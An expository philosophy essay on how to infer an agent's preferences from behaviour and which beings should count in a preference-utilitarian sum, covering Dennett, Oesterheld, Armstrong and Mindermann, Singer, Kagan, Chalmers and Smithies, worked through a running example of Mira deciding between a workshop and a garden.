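In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires. If a woman phones her husband and asks him to pick up wine on his way home with his boss, we can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. We would have to trace an enormous number of particles to predict this from the physical stance.

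Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires. He considers the objection that a lectern would then qualify, since we could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because describing it this way doesn't let us predict anything we didn't already know.

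The thermostat is harder to exclude. We can correctly predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough, but an engineer could predict this without mentioning beliefs. If that disqualified the thermostat, it might disqualify humans too. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone. Dennett replies that such Martians would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and sounds, with much the same effect on the market. We can see what these have in common only by taking the intentional stance.

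This reply keeps humans as agents, but it does not rule out the thermostat. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, though these have very little definite content because the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment. Agency is a matter of degree on this view, since the thermostat's states would become more clearly about heating a room if we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel.

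*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition, under which a desire must unify behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal's desire for food unifies the many ways it seeks food in response to many different sensations, and probably no single physiological mechanism accounts for just those behaviours. A simple thermostat seems to fail because one mechanism explains every movement of its switch, and Mira's irrigation controller would fail for the same reason.

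Dennett also accepts that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes or wants. When someone deceives himself, two interpretations may predict his behaviour about equally well, and neither has to be the true one. Some entries in the preference term may therefore have no single correct value.

### Oesterheld's formula

Oesterheld uses probability theory to turn the intentional stance into a formula that doesn't require a list of agents. His model world is a cellular automaton, typically a grid of cells. Each cell has a finite number of possible states, such as black or white, and a fixed rule determines the grid's next state from its present one. A structure is a pattern of states on some finite set of cells. A dog in this world would be a structure, and so would a stone, or half the dog plus some of the air beside it. A history, h, is the entire sequence of states the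 world goes through, and a utility function, u, assigns a number to each history.

To find out what an unfamiliar organism wants, we might put it in different surroundings and see what it tends to increase. This is not enough by itself. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases around almost everything, so its increase around a dog is no sign that the dog wants disorder. Some utility functions are also so contrived that we should doubt them from the start. Oesterheld combines these considerations with Bayes' theorem:

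P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str)

Here str means that a particular structure exists at a particular time. The prior, P(u), is the plausibility of the goal u before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests giving a higher prior to simpler goals, meaning those that a shorter computer program can specify. The likelihood, P(str | u), is the probability that an approximately rational chooser trying to maximise u would choose this structure for that place and time. If nearly every structure would serve u equally well, as when the goal is to maximise entropy, the chooser has no special reason to pick this one, and the likelihood is low. P(str) is the sum of P(str | u) × P(u) over all utility functions, which makes the posterior probabilities, P(u | str), add up to 1.

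Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "maximising u was the goal of whatever chose this structure", because the second statement describes a process that could have produced the evidence. The chooser is imaginary. But the two statements aren't always equivalent. A carpenter who wants to drive nails would choose a hammer, so the formula may assign the hammer a preference for driven nails, though most people would say that only the carpenter has that preference.

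The welfare of a structure is its expected utility, taken over its possible goals instead of over uncertain outcomes:

U(str) = Σᵤ P(u | str) × u(h)

If a structure has one goal with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and the actual history scores 10 on the first and 2 on the second, its welfare is the weighted average, 7.6. In Oesterheld's view, only the physical structure exists, so there is no hidden true figure for this average to estimate.

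The value of the whole history is then the sum of the welfare of every structure at every time step i:

Total = Σᵢ Σₛₜᵣ Σᵤ P(u | str at i) × u(h)

The sum includes stones as well as dogs. Oesterheld expects the stones to drop out because most of their probability should go to constant functions, which assign every history the same number. If that number is zero, a constant function adds nothing to the total. The posterior probabilities thus partly serve the same purpose as the moral weights wⱼ in Mira's formula.

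A sum over every structure also includes many overlapping ones. Ten cells have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own structure, and something that lasts for a hundred time steps is counted a hundred times. Large and long-lived agents might therefore count for far more than small and short-lived ones, for no obvious moral reason.

Oesterheld acknowledges that no computer could calculate the total, because it includes infinitely many terms and the simplicity prior is incomputable, and that applying the formula to the real world would require information about every particle. He also notes that the sum may not converge, or may depend on the order of its terms, although comparing two histories term by term sometimes avoids these problems. He leaves aside how to put different agents' utilities on a common scale.

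The likelihood depends on a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which one is correct. Causal decision theorists recommend the act that would cause the best results, while evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best evidence of good results. A chooser might select different structures under the two theories, so we could attribute different preferences to the same object depending on which theory we use.

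### A hundred possible structures

Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total. A small case illustrates how this could happen. Suppose that 100 different structures could fill a region, and only one of them is effective at achieving a certain goal. The goal has a prior of 0.1, and the constant function has a prior of 0.9. A chooser with the goal picks the effective structure with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. Under the constant function, all 100 structures are equally likely. The posterior probability of the goal is then:

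effective structure: (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

each ineffective structure: (0.1 × 0.5/99) / (0.1 × 0.5/99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.05

The effective structure gets much more weight than any single ineffective one. But if the world contains a thousand ineffective structures, each with a weight of about 0.053, their total weight is about 53, more than sixty times that of the only structure that helps achieve the goal.

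A more reliable chooser reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the chooser picks the effective structure 99 per cent of the time, each ineffective structure has a weight of only 0.0011. A thousand of them still outweigh the effective one, by 1.1 to 0.92, and a garden contains far more than a thousand inert things for every animal in it.

A defender of the formula could reply that every goal has an opposite. If the prior makes a goal and its opposite equally plausible, and a stone is equally useless for both, the stone's two small weights cancel. But they have to cancel almost exactly, since even a slight imbalance becomes large when we multiply it by the number of stones. We could instead ignore any structure whose posterior probability of having a goal is below some threshold. This would remove the stones, but it would also draw the sharp line between agents and other objects that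 the formula was supposed to avoid.

In a later paper, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld questions relying on exact physical structure. Someone who knew the precise arrangement of a person's brain could deduce many things the person does not know, so this is a poor way to find that person's beliefs. He suggests looking instead at the algorithm an organism carries out, and thinks this may be a better way to find preferences too. However, he admits that it is difficult to say which computation a physical object performs.

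### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also apply Bayes' theorem to the intentional stance, but they use only a system's behaviour. They compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent explanation is a goal that the system pursues more or less competently. If the two start out equally likely, then:

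P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Physics explains a stone's fall more easily than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish would not explain the shape of the stone's path. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to explain by a goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while the network's mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature".

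Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their last move, while the possible agents wanted to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device explanation was much more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because no simple reactive rule would have got it there.

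In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It counted as an agent if the agent explanations allowed for a change of goal, and otherwise as a device. The result depends on which explanations the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept this, describing the probability as subjective. Dennett, by contrast, maintains that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact. Subjective probabilities are acceptable for predicting a triangle's movements, but it would be odd if a dog's preferences counted for less because the observer had a faster computer.

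The method also requires someone to first identify the system and its inputs and outputs, so it cannot replace Oesterheld's sum over all structures. But it avoids his problem with stones because it gives stones their own explanation. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about things it cannot observe directly and acting optimally on those beliefs to reach a goal. This test does not compare predictions.

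Mira's irrigation controller is as borderline as the thermostat. If the agent explanation has a probability of about one half and she uses that as a weight, the controller's +1.0 in her table becomes +0.5. She would still have to decide whether being an agent is enough to give something moral status.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Even when we are sure that something is an agent, its behaviour may not reveal what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a pair, (p, R). The reward function R represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

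For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, a process that turns what an agent wants into what it does, that connects the two. The proof uses a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the agent wants. Jack, for example, has decided to quit smoking but goes on smoking. He might want to quit and be bad at acting on what he wants, or he might want to smoke and be good at it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so his behaviour alone can't show which is right.

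| What Jack wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To quit | He gives in to cravings |
| To smoke | He does what he wants |
| Nothing in particular | He smokes regardless of what he wants |
| To avoid everything he does | He always does the opposite of what he wants |

Watching Jack for longer, or in more situations, would not rule out any row, because we can extend each one to cover whatever he does next. His statement that he wants to quit doesn't rule any out either, because speaking is also behaviour, and it is evidence of his wishes only if we assume he usually tells the truth about them.

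We cannot identify an agent's preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, a planner and a reward, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the pair in which the agent wants nothing and the pair in which it plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what it does are both close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

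A realistic account of a human being is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, based partly on the fact that nobody has yet found a simple theory of human irrationality.

People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Dennett's rule that we should attribute the desires a system ought to have is one such assumption. Oesterheld makes another when he assumes that the imaginary chooser is approximately rational. We could also assume that people always do what they most want, but then, as niplav notes, we would never find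 an unsatisfied preference. So the result means that to find Jack's preferences we have to assume something we can't learn by watching him, not that his preferences are unknowable.

### Recent methods for inferring values

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its actions, has had considerable practical success with such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

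But a model can predict choices well and still be wrong about preferences. Rawat and Rust explain that this can happen even when the agent is rational and we know its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. We could add a reward for arriving in each situation and take it back on departure, adjusted for discounting, and the agent would behave the same way. If the chances of moving from one situation to another then changed, the original and altered rewards could lead to different choices. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation, though a wrong assumption gives wrong preferences. Observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments can also determine its rewards, up to a constant. The second method would not help with Jack, because we don't know whether he is rational.

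Mira needs to know the strength of each preference for her sum, but strength is especially hard to infer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that, over time, such a person does almost as well on average as if she had made the best choice from the start, we can learn her favourite from her behaviour, but not how much she prefers it to the alternatives.

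An observer can estimate how strongly a person prefers one option to another if the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If the person eventually chooses thrillers 80 per cent of the time and comedies 20 per cent, the difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2)/β, or about 1.39/β. That is about 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2. The observer has to assume a value for β, and doubling that value halves the apparent strength of the preference.

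Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs causes similar problems. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. We know what it is trying to maximise and have seen the results of all its decisions, but we may be unable to predict which treatment it would choose for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In their example, the system's estimate of one treatment's expected advantage over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) likewise obtains a set of possible utility functions, this time for agents for whom attention takes effort. A range of values in Mira's table would be less convenient than a single number,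 but it would show this uncertainty.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid having to specify how people make mistakes by training a model on behaviour whose reward is already known. The model learns to infer rewards from new behaviour of the same kind. The method works well on simulated robot tasks, even with very poor demonstrations. Its weakness for ethics is that someone must first supply correct examples. Researchers can give people a goal and watch how they pursue it, but people may pursue their own goals differently, and nobody has an independent record of what hens want.

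*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes an approach we can use to infer a person's unknown values from their beliefs and the values we already know. Suppose Miriam believes a vaccine will reduce her chance of getting flu from 0.3 to 0.1, and avoiding flu is worth 10 to her. Then being vaccinated is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, even if we have never seen her make that choice. We can make such inferences even about events that nobody has experienced, which we could not do from behaviour alone. But we first need to know some of what a person believes and values, and this can be hard to tell from what they do. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

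Mira can ask her neighbour what he wants, check his answers against what he does, and assume that he is reasonably honest and sensible. For the hens, she has only their behaviour and whatever she assumes about how hens choose. Suppose she can infer from this only that each hen would lose between 0.05 and 0.5 if she built the workshop. If she leaves out the dog and the controller and counts each hen as much as a person, the total is +0.1 at the lower figure, so she builds the workshop, and −4.4 at the higher figure, so she keeps the garden.

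## Deciding who counts by intelligence, agency or consciousness

Even if Mira knew exactly what each hen would lose, she would still have to decide whether to count the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters to some degree for its own sake. Mira's sum includes only beings with moral status.

Philosophers have proposed several tests for moral status, including intelligence, awareness of oneself as existing over time, agency and consciousness. The table shows who in Mira's example would pass each test, and her total if everyone who passes has a weight of 1. We assume that the dog and the hens can feel pleasure and displeasure but are not aware of themselves as existing over time, and that the irrigation controller is an agent without experiences.

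| Test | Who counts | Mira's total |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence | The three humans | +0.6 |
| Awareness of oneself over time | The three humans | +0.6 |
| Capacity for pleasure or displeasure | Humans, dog and hens | −2.9 |
| Consciousness of any kind | Humans, dog and hens | −2.9 |
| Agency | Humans, dog, hens and controller | −1.9 |
| Weight rising with intelligence | Everyone, to different degrees | Depends on the weights |

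The Encyclopedia also distinguishes threshold views from scalar ones. On a threshold view, everyone with enough of some capacity has the same status, but a tiny difference in capacity can make a huge difference in status between two beings. On a scalar view, status rises with the capacity, which risks ranking people against each other.

### A formula for intelligence

Anyone who wants to give more weight to the preferences of more intelligent beings needs a way to measure intelligence in people, hens and machines. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offer one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. In their definition, an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come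 up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is one, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change her guess.

An agent's score is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves that environment's weight in the score. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should try simple explanations first.

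Suppose there are only three environments, and describing them takes 2, 3 and 20 bits. Their shares are 1/4, 1/8 and about one millionth. The third is chess. A simple program that remembers which actions paid off earns 0.9 in the first two environments and nothing at chess, while a chess computer earns 0.1 in the first two, by luck, and 1 at chess:

simple learner: 0.9 × (1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 0.34

chess computer: 0.1 × (1/4 + 1/8) + 0.000001 ≈ 0.04

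Legg and Hutter likewise rank a basic learner above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue could do only one thing.

The formula would make a poor source of moral weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly the whole score comes from environments that take at most 100 bits to describe, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The score also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language we use to measure complexity. Suppose a hen scores 0.8 in each of the two simple environments and a person scores 0.9. The person also plays chess perfectly, while the hen can't play at all. The hen's overall score is then about 0.89 of the person's. If we used a language that described chess in a single bit, chess would have a share of 1/2, and the hen's score would be only 0.36 of the person's, even though neither the hen nor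 the person had changed.

Some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, so even an agent that acts at random, such as a tossed coin, scores above zero and would have some moral weight.

A better measure would avoid these oddities but not the main difficulty, which is that skill at getting rewards differs from having something at stake. A hen that is bad at escaping foxes does not want to escape any less. The rewards in the formula also come from the environment, so the score doesn't measure what the agent prefers. Legg and Hutter designed the formula to compare machines, and it places no limits on an agent's inner workings, so two agents that behaved identically would get the same score even if only one of them could feel anything.

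### Bentham and Singer on suffering

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) argues that intelligence has no bearing on whether a being's suffering counts. He begins with humans, who differ in intelligence, strength and kindness. If human equality depended on people being equal in such ways, we would have to give it up. He concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat people, which requires us to give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. Greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another for his own ends, and Singer asks how it could entitle humans to use animals. Equal consideration may still lead to different treatment, such as not giving pigs the right to vote, because they cannot use it.

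Bentham had made a similar argument when Britain still permitted slavery in its dominions. He compared the number of an animal's legs to the colour of a person's skin, and observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. He wrote that the question was not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

Singer argues that the capacity to suffer is a less arbitrary boundary than intelligence, because a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things before it can have interests at all. Kicking a stone along the road makes no difference to its welfare, but a mouse can suffer, so it has an interest in not being tormented.

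The argument about intelligence is strong, because intelligence does not make a toothache worse. But *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson 1999) describes an uncomfortable consequence. If we had to give a toothache to a child or a slightly worse one to a young rat, we should apparently spare the rat. Singer accepts conclusions that conflict with common sense, which he considers a poor guide to the treatment of animals.

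His claim that beings without feelings have no interests is harder for a preference utilitarian to accept. Someone who objects to secretly reading a friend's diary already thinks that frustrating a preference can matter even if nobody feels the frustration, so they need a reason other than lack of feelings to exclude the irrigation controller.

### Awareness of oneself over time

Singer accepts that killing may raise a separate issue, because it frustrates the plans that most humans have for the future. Philosophers often use "person" for a being that is aware of itself as existing over time, whatever its species. A person in this sense seems to lose more by dying than a rabbit does.

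According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can give us a stronger reason to save the person without giving her a higher status. The difference may lie entirely in how much each has to lose. In Mira's formula, that difference would then belong in the utilities uⱼ, not in the weights wⱼ. If someone has plans for next year, her death frustrates more preferences, but her dislike of noise counts no more than a rabbit's equally strong dislike.

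If Mira instead made awareness over time a condition for counting at all, she would exclude newborn babies along with the hens. She would also need to explain why a hen's lack of plans for tomorrow means that its present wish to scratch about in the garden does not matter.

### Kagan's case for degrees

The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls Singer's kind of position unitarianism, because it recognises only one moral status. He defends a hierarchy, in which animals count but count for less than people. His argument has two premises:

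1. The features that make a being matter morally come in degrees.
2. Unless something special prevents it, beings that have more of these features should count for more.

It follows that people count for more than animals, and some animals for more than others. Kagan still describes the way people treat animals now as a moral horror, and he does not mean this ranking to excuse it.

The second premise needs support, because a feature can qualify someone for a benefit even if having more of that feature doesn't entitle them to more of the benefit. Citizens have to be old enough to vote, but the elderly don't get extra votes. Kagan relies largely on judgements about cases. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) describes a case in which a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of wellbeing at stake. Kagan is inclined to think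 it better to help the person. Many people would agree, but that may be because they favour their own kind or fail to imagine that the animal has as much to lose.

Kagan also argues from fairness. Many people think we should give priority to those who are worst off. If animals count equally and their lives generally contain less wellbeing than ours, this principle would require us to devote nearly all our efforts to them, which Kagan considers too demanding. Brouwer and van der Deijl think unitarians can resist this argument. The argument doesn't apply to a plain sum such as Mira's, which gives no priority to the worst off, but it would apply if she included such a priority in V.

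Another difficulty for hierarchy is that a being's capacities already affect how much it has at stake. Unitarians would normally save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, because a person's life contains more that is worth having, such as deep relationships and knowledge. If the person has ten times as much at stake and we also give her six times the weight, she counts sixty times as much as the mouse, and the same capacities account for both factors. Kagan can accept this result, but he needs a reason to apply the second factor when the first already reflects her capacities.

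Kagan expects the best version of his theory to have only about half a dozen levels of status, because people could not reliably apply a finer scale. As an illustration, he suggests a level for people and five for animals:

- animals close to being persons, such as great apes and dolphins
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots
- a middle group that includes rabbits and cows
- fish, reptiles and most birds
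- insects and spiders

We would normally decide an animal's moral status by what kind of animal it is, with exceptions for extraordinary individuals. If a vitamin enabled a golden retriever to write poetry and discuss its summer plans with us, the dog would have the same moral status as a human adult.

Mira can work out how low the animals' weights would have to be for her to build. If the dog and the hens share a weight w, her total is:

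0.6 − 0.5w − 3.0w = 0.6 − 3.5w

This is zero when w is about 0.17, so she builds if each animal counts for less than about a sixth of a person. On Kagan's illustrative scale, however, the dog is two levels above the hens. With separate weights d for the dog and h for each hen, the break-even point is:

h = 0.2 − d/6

If the dog counts for half as much as a person, Mira keeps the garden when each hen's weight is above about 0.12. If the dog counts fully, a hen's weight only has to be above one thirtieth. Uncertainty about consciousness can have the same effect as a low weight. If Mira gives full weight to every conscious being, is sure the dog is conscious, and thinks there is more than a one in thirty chance that hens are, the expected total is higher if she keeps the garden. Kagan does not attach numbers to his levels, so she could accept his hierarchy and still not know what to do.

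### Infants and people with severe impairments

A problem with tests based on mental capacities is that they exclude humans who lack those capacities. Singer asks whether a scientist who experiments on an adult ape would do the same to an orphaned human infant, who is less aware of what is happening than the ape and no more sensitive to pain. If not, Singer thinks the scientist is discriminating by species.

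A common reply is that the infant will develop the capacities the ape lacks. But the potential to become something does not always bring the rights that go with it. For example, a potential president of the United States cannot command its army. Defenders of potential respond that we do treat people differently because of it, as when we give scholarships to children who might become fine musicians. Even if they are right, the argument does not cover people with severe and permanent brain damage.

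Kagan suggests that such a person has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities because she could have been a person in the full sense, which he calls modal personhood. Her status may still be lower than that of other humans, although he adds that the best practical rules might give the highest status to all but the most extreme cases. It is hard to see why a capacity she has never had and never will have should make her present preferences count for more. If it does, we would need to know which unrealised possibilities matter, since the retriever could have received the vitamin.

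Mira could include the preferences of the parents, who care about how others treat their child. This would protect most infants in practice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would not protect them for their own sake, and it would not protect an orphan whom nobody loved. The usual way to include every human is to appeal to species membership or likeness to humans, which raises further questions.

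### Ranking animals without ranking people

Ordinary adults differ in their capacities too. Arneson uses the name "Singer Problem" for the difficulty of finding a principle that ranks animals below humans because of their lesser mental capacities without also ranking some humans below others.

Arneson considers a view he calls Threshold Utilitarianism, on which the interests of beings above a certain mental level count for more. A small child's pleasure in a piece of candy would then matter more than a monkey's equal pleasure. Most people would agree about the monkey, but Arneson asks why differences above the threshold should not matter too. He compares the view to a theory on which taller is better and everyone over six feet tall has first-class status. Its defenders would have to explain why someone well over six feet does not outrank someone who is barely six feet tall. John Rawls proposed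 a threshold of this kind, based on a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is good. Arneson objects that Rawls neither said where the threshold falls nor gave a good reason to ignore differences above it.

A capacity that someone either has or lacks would solve the problem. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a person is someone who has desires about which of her own desires should move her to act. Arneson imagines two kinds of deer, alike except that one kind, when in heat, feels a passing wish that its desire to graze would go away. It would be strange if this wish made those deer persons. Immanuel Kant emphasised the capacity to set oneself goals. Arneson imagines a creature that sets itself a goal three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. It has the capacity, but we would hardly call it our equal. People impress us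 by choosing goals sensibly and weighing complicated reasons, which they do to different degrees.

Kagan's scheme could avoid ranking ordinary adults by status, because it has only about six levels and would be unlikely to need more than one for them. A dull villain and a saintly genius would then have the same status. This equality depends on our being bad at judging each other's capacities and at following complicated rules. Arneson doubts that a similar defence of equality captures what most people believe. They do not regard human equality merely as a useful tool that they could give up if they had better tests of people's capacities.

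He concludes that the problem gives utilitarianism some indirect support, since a utilitarian can count similar interests equally without first sorting beings into classes. But a utilitarian theory may still rank beings if it gives great value to intellectual achievement, because geniuses will then have more at stake than other people, much as humans have more at stake than baboons. Preference utilitarianism avoids this only if it measures how strongly people want things and ignores how refined their wants are.

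Giving the humans different weights would make little difference to Mira. Their total would fall to zero only if the neighbour counted twice as much as she or the stranger does (1.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0). A being far more intelligent than humans could make a much larger difference. If its weight were 100 and it preferred the garden by only 0.01, it would contribute −1.0, outweighing the humans' +0.6.

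Kagan finds it humbling but not unacceptable that superior beings might outrank us. A threshold at the human level would prevent this by giving everyone above the line the same weight. But superior beings could draw a line above us for the same reason that we draw one above hens, and Kagan himself finds it hard to see what would be so special about the normal human range. Anyone who would object to being outranked in this way has some reason to doubt that hens should count for less because they are less intelligent.

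### Agency without feeling

Kagan also thinks a being can matter without being able to feel. In his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), which Brouwer and van der Deijl discuss, he defines agency as having preferences and desires and acting on them. He understands a desire as a disposition to act in ways that tend to bring something about if one's beliefs are true. A machine could have desires in this sense without any experiences. His example is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he thinks turning HAL off permanently would wrong it. He also imagines robots from another planet that have no experiences but express deep concern for their offspring.

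Brouwer and van der Deijl object that this definition covers far too much. Dennett's thermostat has beliefs and desires of this kind, and so perhaps does moss, which grows away from the sun towards damp, dark places. Kagan told them he could require more complex representations of the world and more varied responses to it, which would include HAL and exclude thermostats and plants. They are not convinced this line can be drawn in a principled way.

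Kagan could avoid drawing a line by giving more complex systems more weight, much as Tomasik gives a thermostat an extremely small weight. This would answer the objection for a single thermostat, but very many simple systems could still together outweigh a few complex ones, as with Oesterheld's stones.

Brouwer and van der Deijl also argue that caring about something, in the sense that matters for ethics, involves an experience of caring. They think that without this experience the robots' distress is only behaviour, and anyone moved by it has in a sense been fooled. But Kagan denies this, so the example of the robots will not persuade either side.

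### Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers separates experience from pleasure by imagining Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel happiness, suffering, pleasure or pain. They may still want to advance science, help others or raise a family. Spock in *Star Trek* is less extreme, since he has some feelings. Smithies discusses Vulcans at length in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*.

Chalmers compares Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure, with zombies, imaginary beings that behave just as people do but have no experiences. Chalmers and Smithies agree that you should steer a runaway trolley towards five zombies if it would otherwise kill one conscious human. But Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan just to save an hour on the way to work. He concludes that every conscious being has moral status, whether or not it can feel pleasure.

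Smithies answers that destroying a beautiful rainforest to save an hour would also be monstrous, although a rainforest has no welfare. He explains that things can matter because conscious beings value them. We can test this explanation by supposing that nobody else knows or cares about the Vulcan. Many people would still think it wrong to run him over while he was asking the driver to stop. Smithies could say that consciousness is valuable in itself, as he thinks beauty may be. That would explain why killing the Vulcan is a loss to the world, but not why the driver also seems to wrong him.

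Smithies has a better argument against the claim that consciousness alone is enough for moral status. He imagines Blobs, creatures that drift along the sea floor and have sensations and thoughts. A Blob may think "That is red", but it doesn't care whether red things are near it or even whether it survives. Nothing we do seems to make a Blob's life go better or worse for it. Its moral status hardly matters to preference utilitarians, because a being with no preferences adds nothing to the total preference satisfaction.

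Vulcans, unlike Blobs, appear to have preferences. Smithies denies this, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on or from the thought of it. Smithies argues as follows:

1. A being has a welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
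2. The radio man's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, so it is not a desire.
3. What is missing is any tendency to feel pleasure at the thought of radios being on.
4. Vulcans have no such tendency towards anything, so they have no desires and no welfare.

He adds that if a disposition to act is what gives Vulcans desires, then zombies have desires too. Chalmers holds that zombies don't count morally, so he cannot argue that Vulcans count because they have goals.

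The third step is the most doubtful, because the radio man's urge is isolated and makes no sense even to him, whereas a Vulcan scientist could explain why a result matters and how it fits into her life's work. Smithies replies that adding complexity would never give the radio man a reason, and that judging something valuable only passes on reasons that come from elsewhere. Brouwer and van der Deijl suggest that a creature might consciously want or long for something without finding the longing pleasant or unpleasant, and they think such a creature would matter. Smithies holds that to feel a desire is already to feel pleasure at the thought of getting what one wants. They therefore disagree about whether conscious wanting can occur without any pleasure, which is hard to test in humans because we rarely have one without a trace of the other.

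Smithies makes pleasure a condition for moral status, but he believes that a person's welfare also depends on whether her experiences match reality, as the experience machine suggests. Mira could follow him by giving entries only to beings that can feel pleasure or displeasure, and then counting their preferences about things they never learn. This would explain why it matters that the friend's diary stays unread, and why the controller's unfelt "frustration" doesn't matter. It would also mean that if her neighbour were a Vulcan, his −0.6 would drop out of the sum and the human total would rise to +1.2, whereas if Chalmers is right that Vulcans count, the total would stay at +0.6.

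### AI systems

*Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* argues that beings with the same capacities deserve equal moral consideration, whatever they are made of, so an artificial consciousness with capacities like ours would be our moral equal. Kagan, Chalmers and Smithies could all agree about such a machine, but they would disagree about an AI system that pursues goals skilfully and may feel nothing. Kagan's view of HAL implies that this system could already matter morally. Chalmers would require it to have some kind of experience, and Smithies would require it to be able to feel pleasure or displeasure, however capable it was.

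The paper holds that a being must have attitudes to count morally. A machine that had the sensation we call pain, but did not mind it, would not be harmed by it. The paper finds no evidence that the machines of its time were conscious, and argues that even if they had attitudes, nobody could know what these were, so people would have an excuse for ignoring them. It also considers whether machines might have interests simply because they are organised towards goals, as some environmental ethicists believe plants do, but concludes that such interests make no difference to what we should do.

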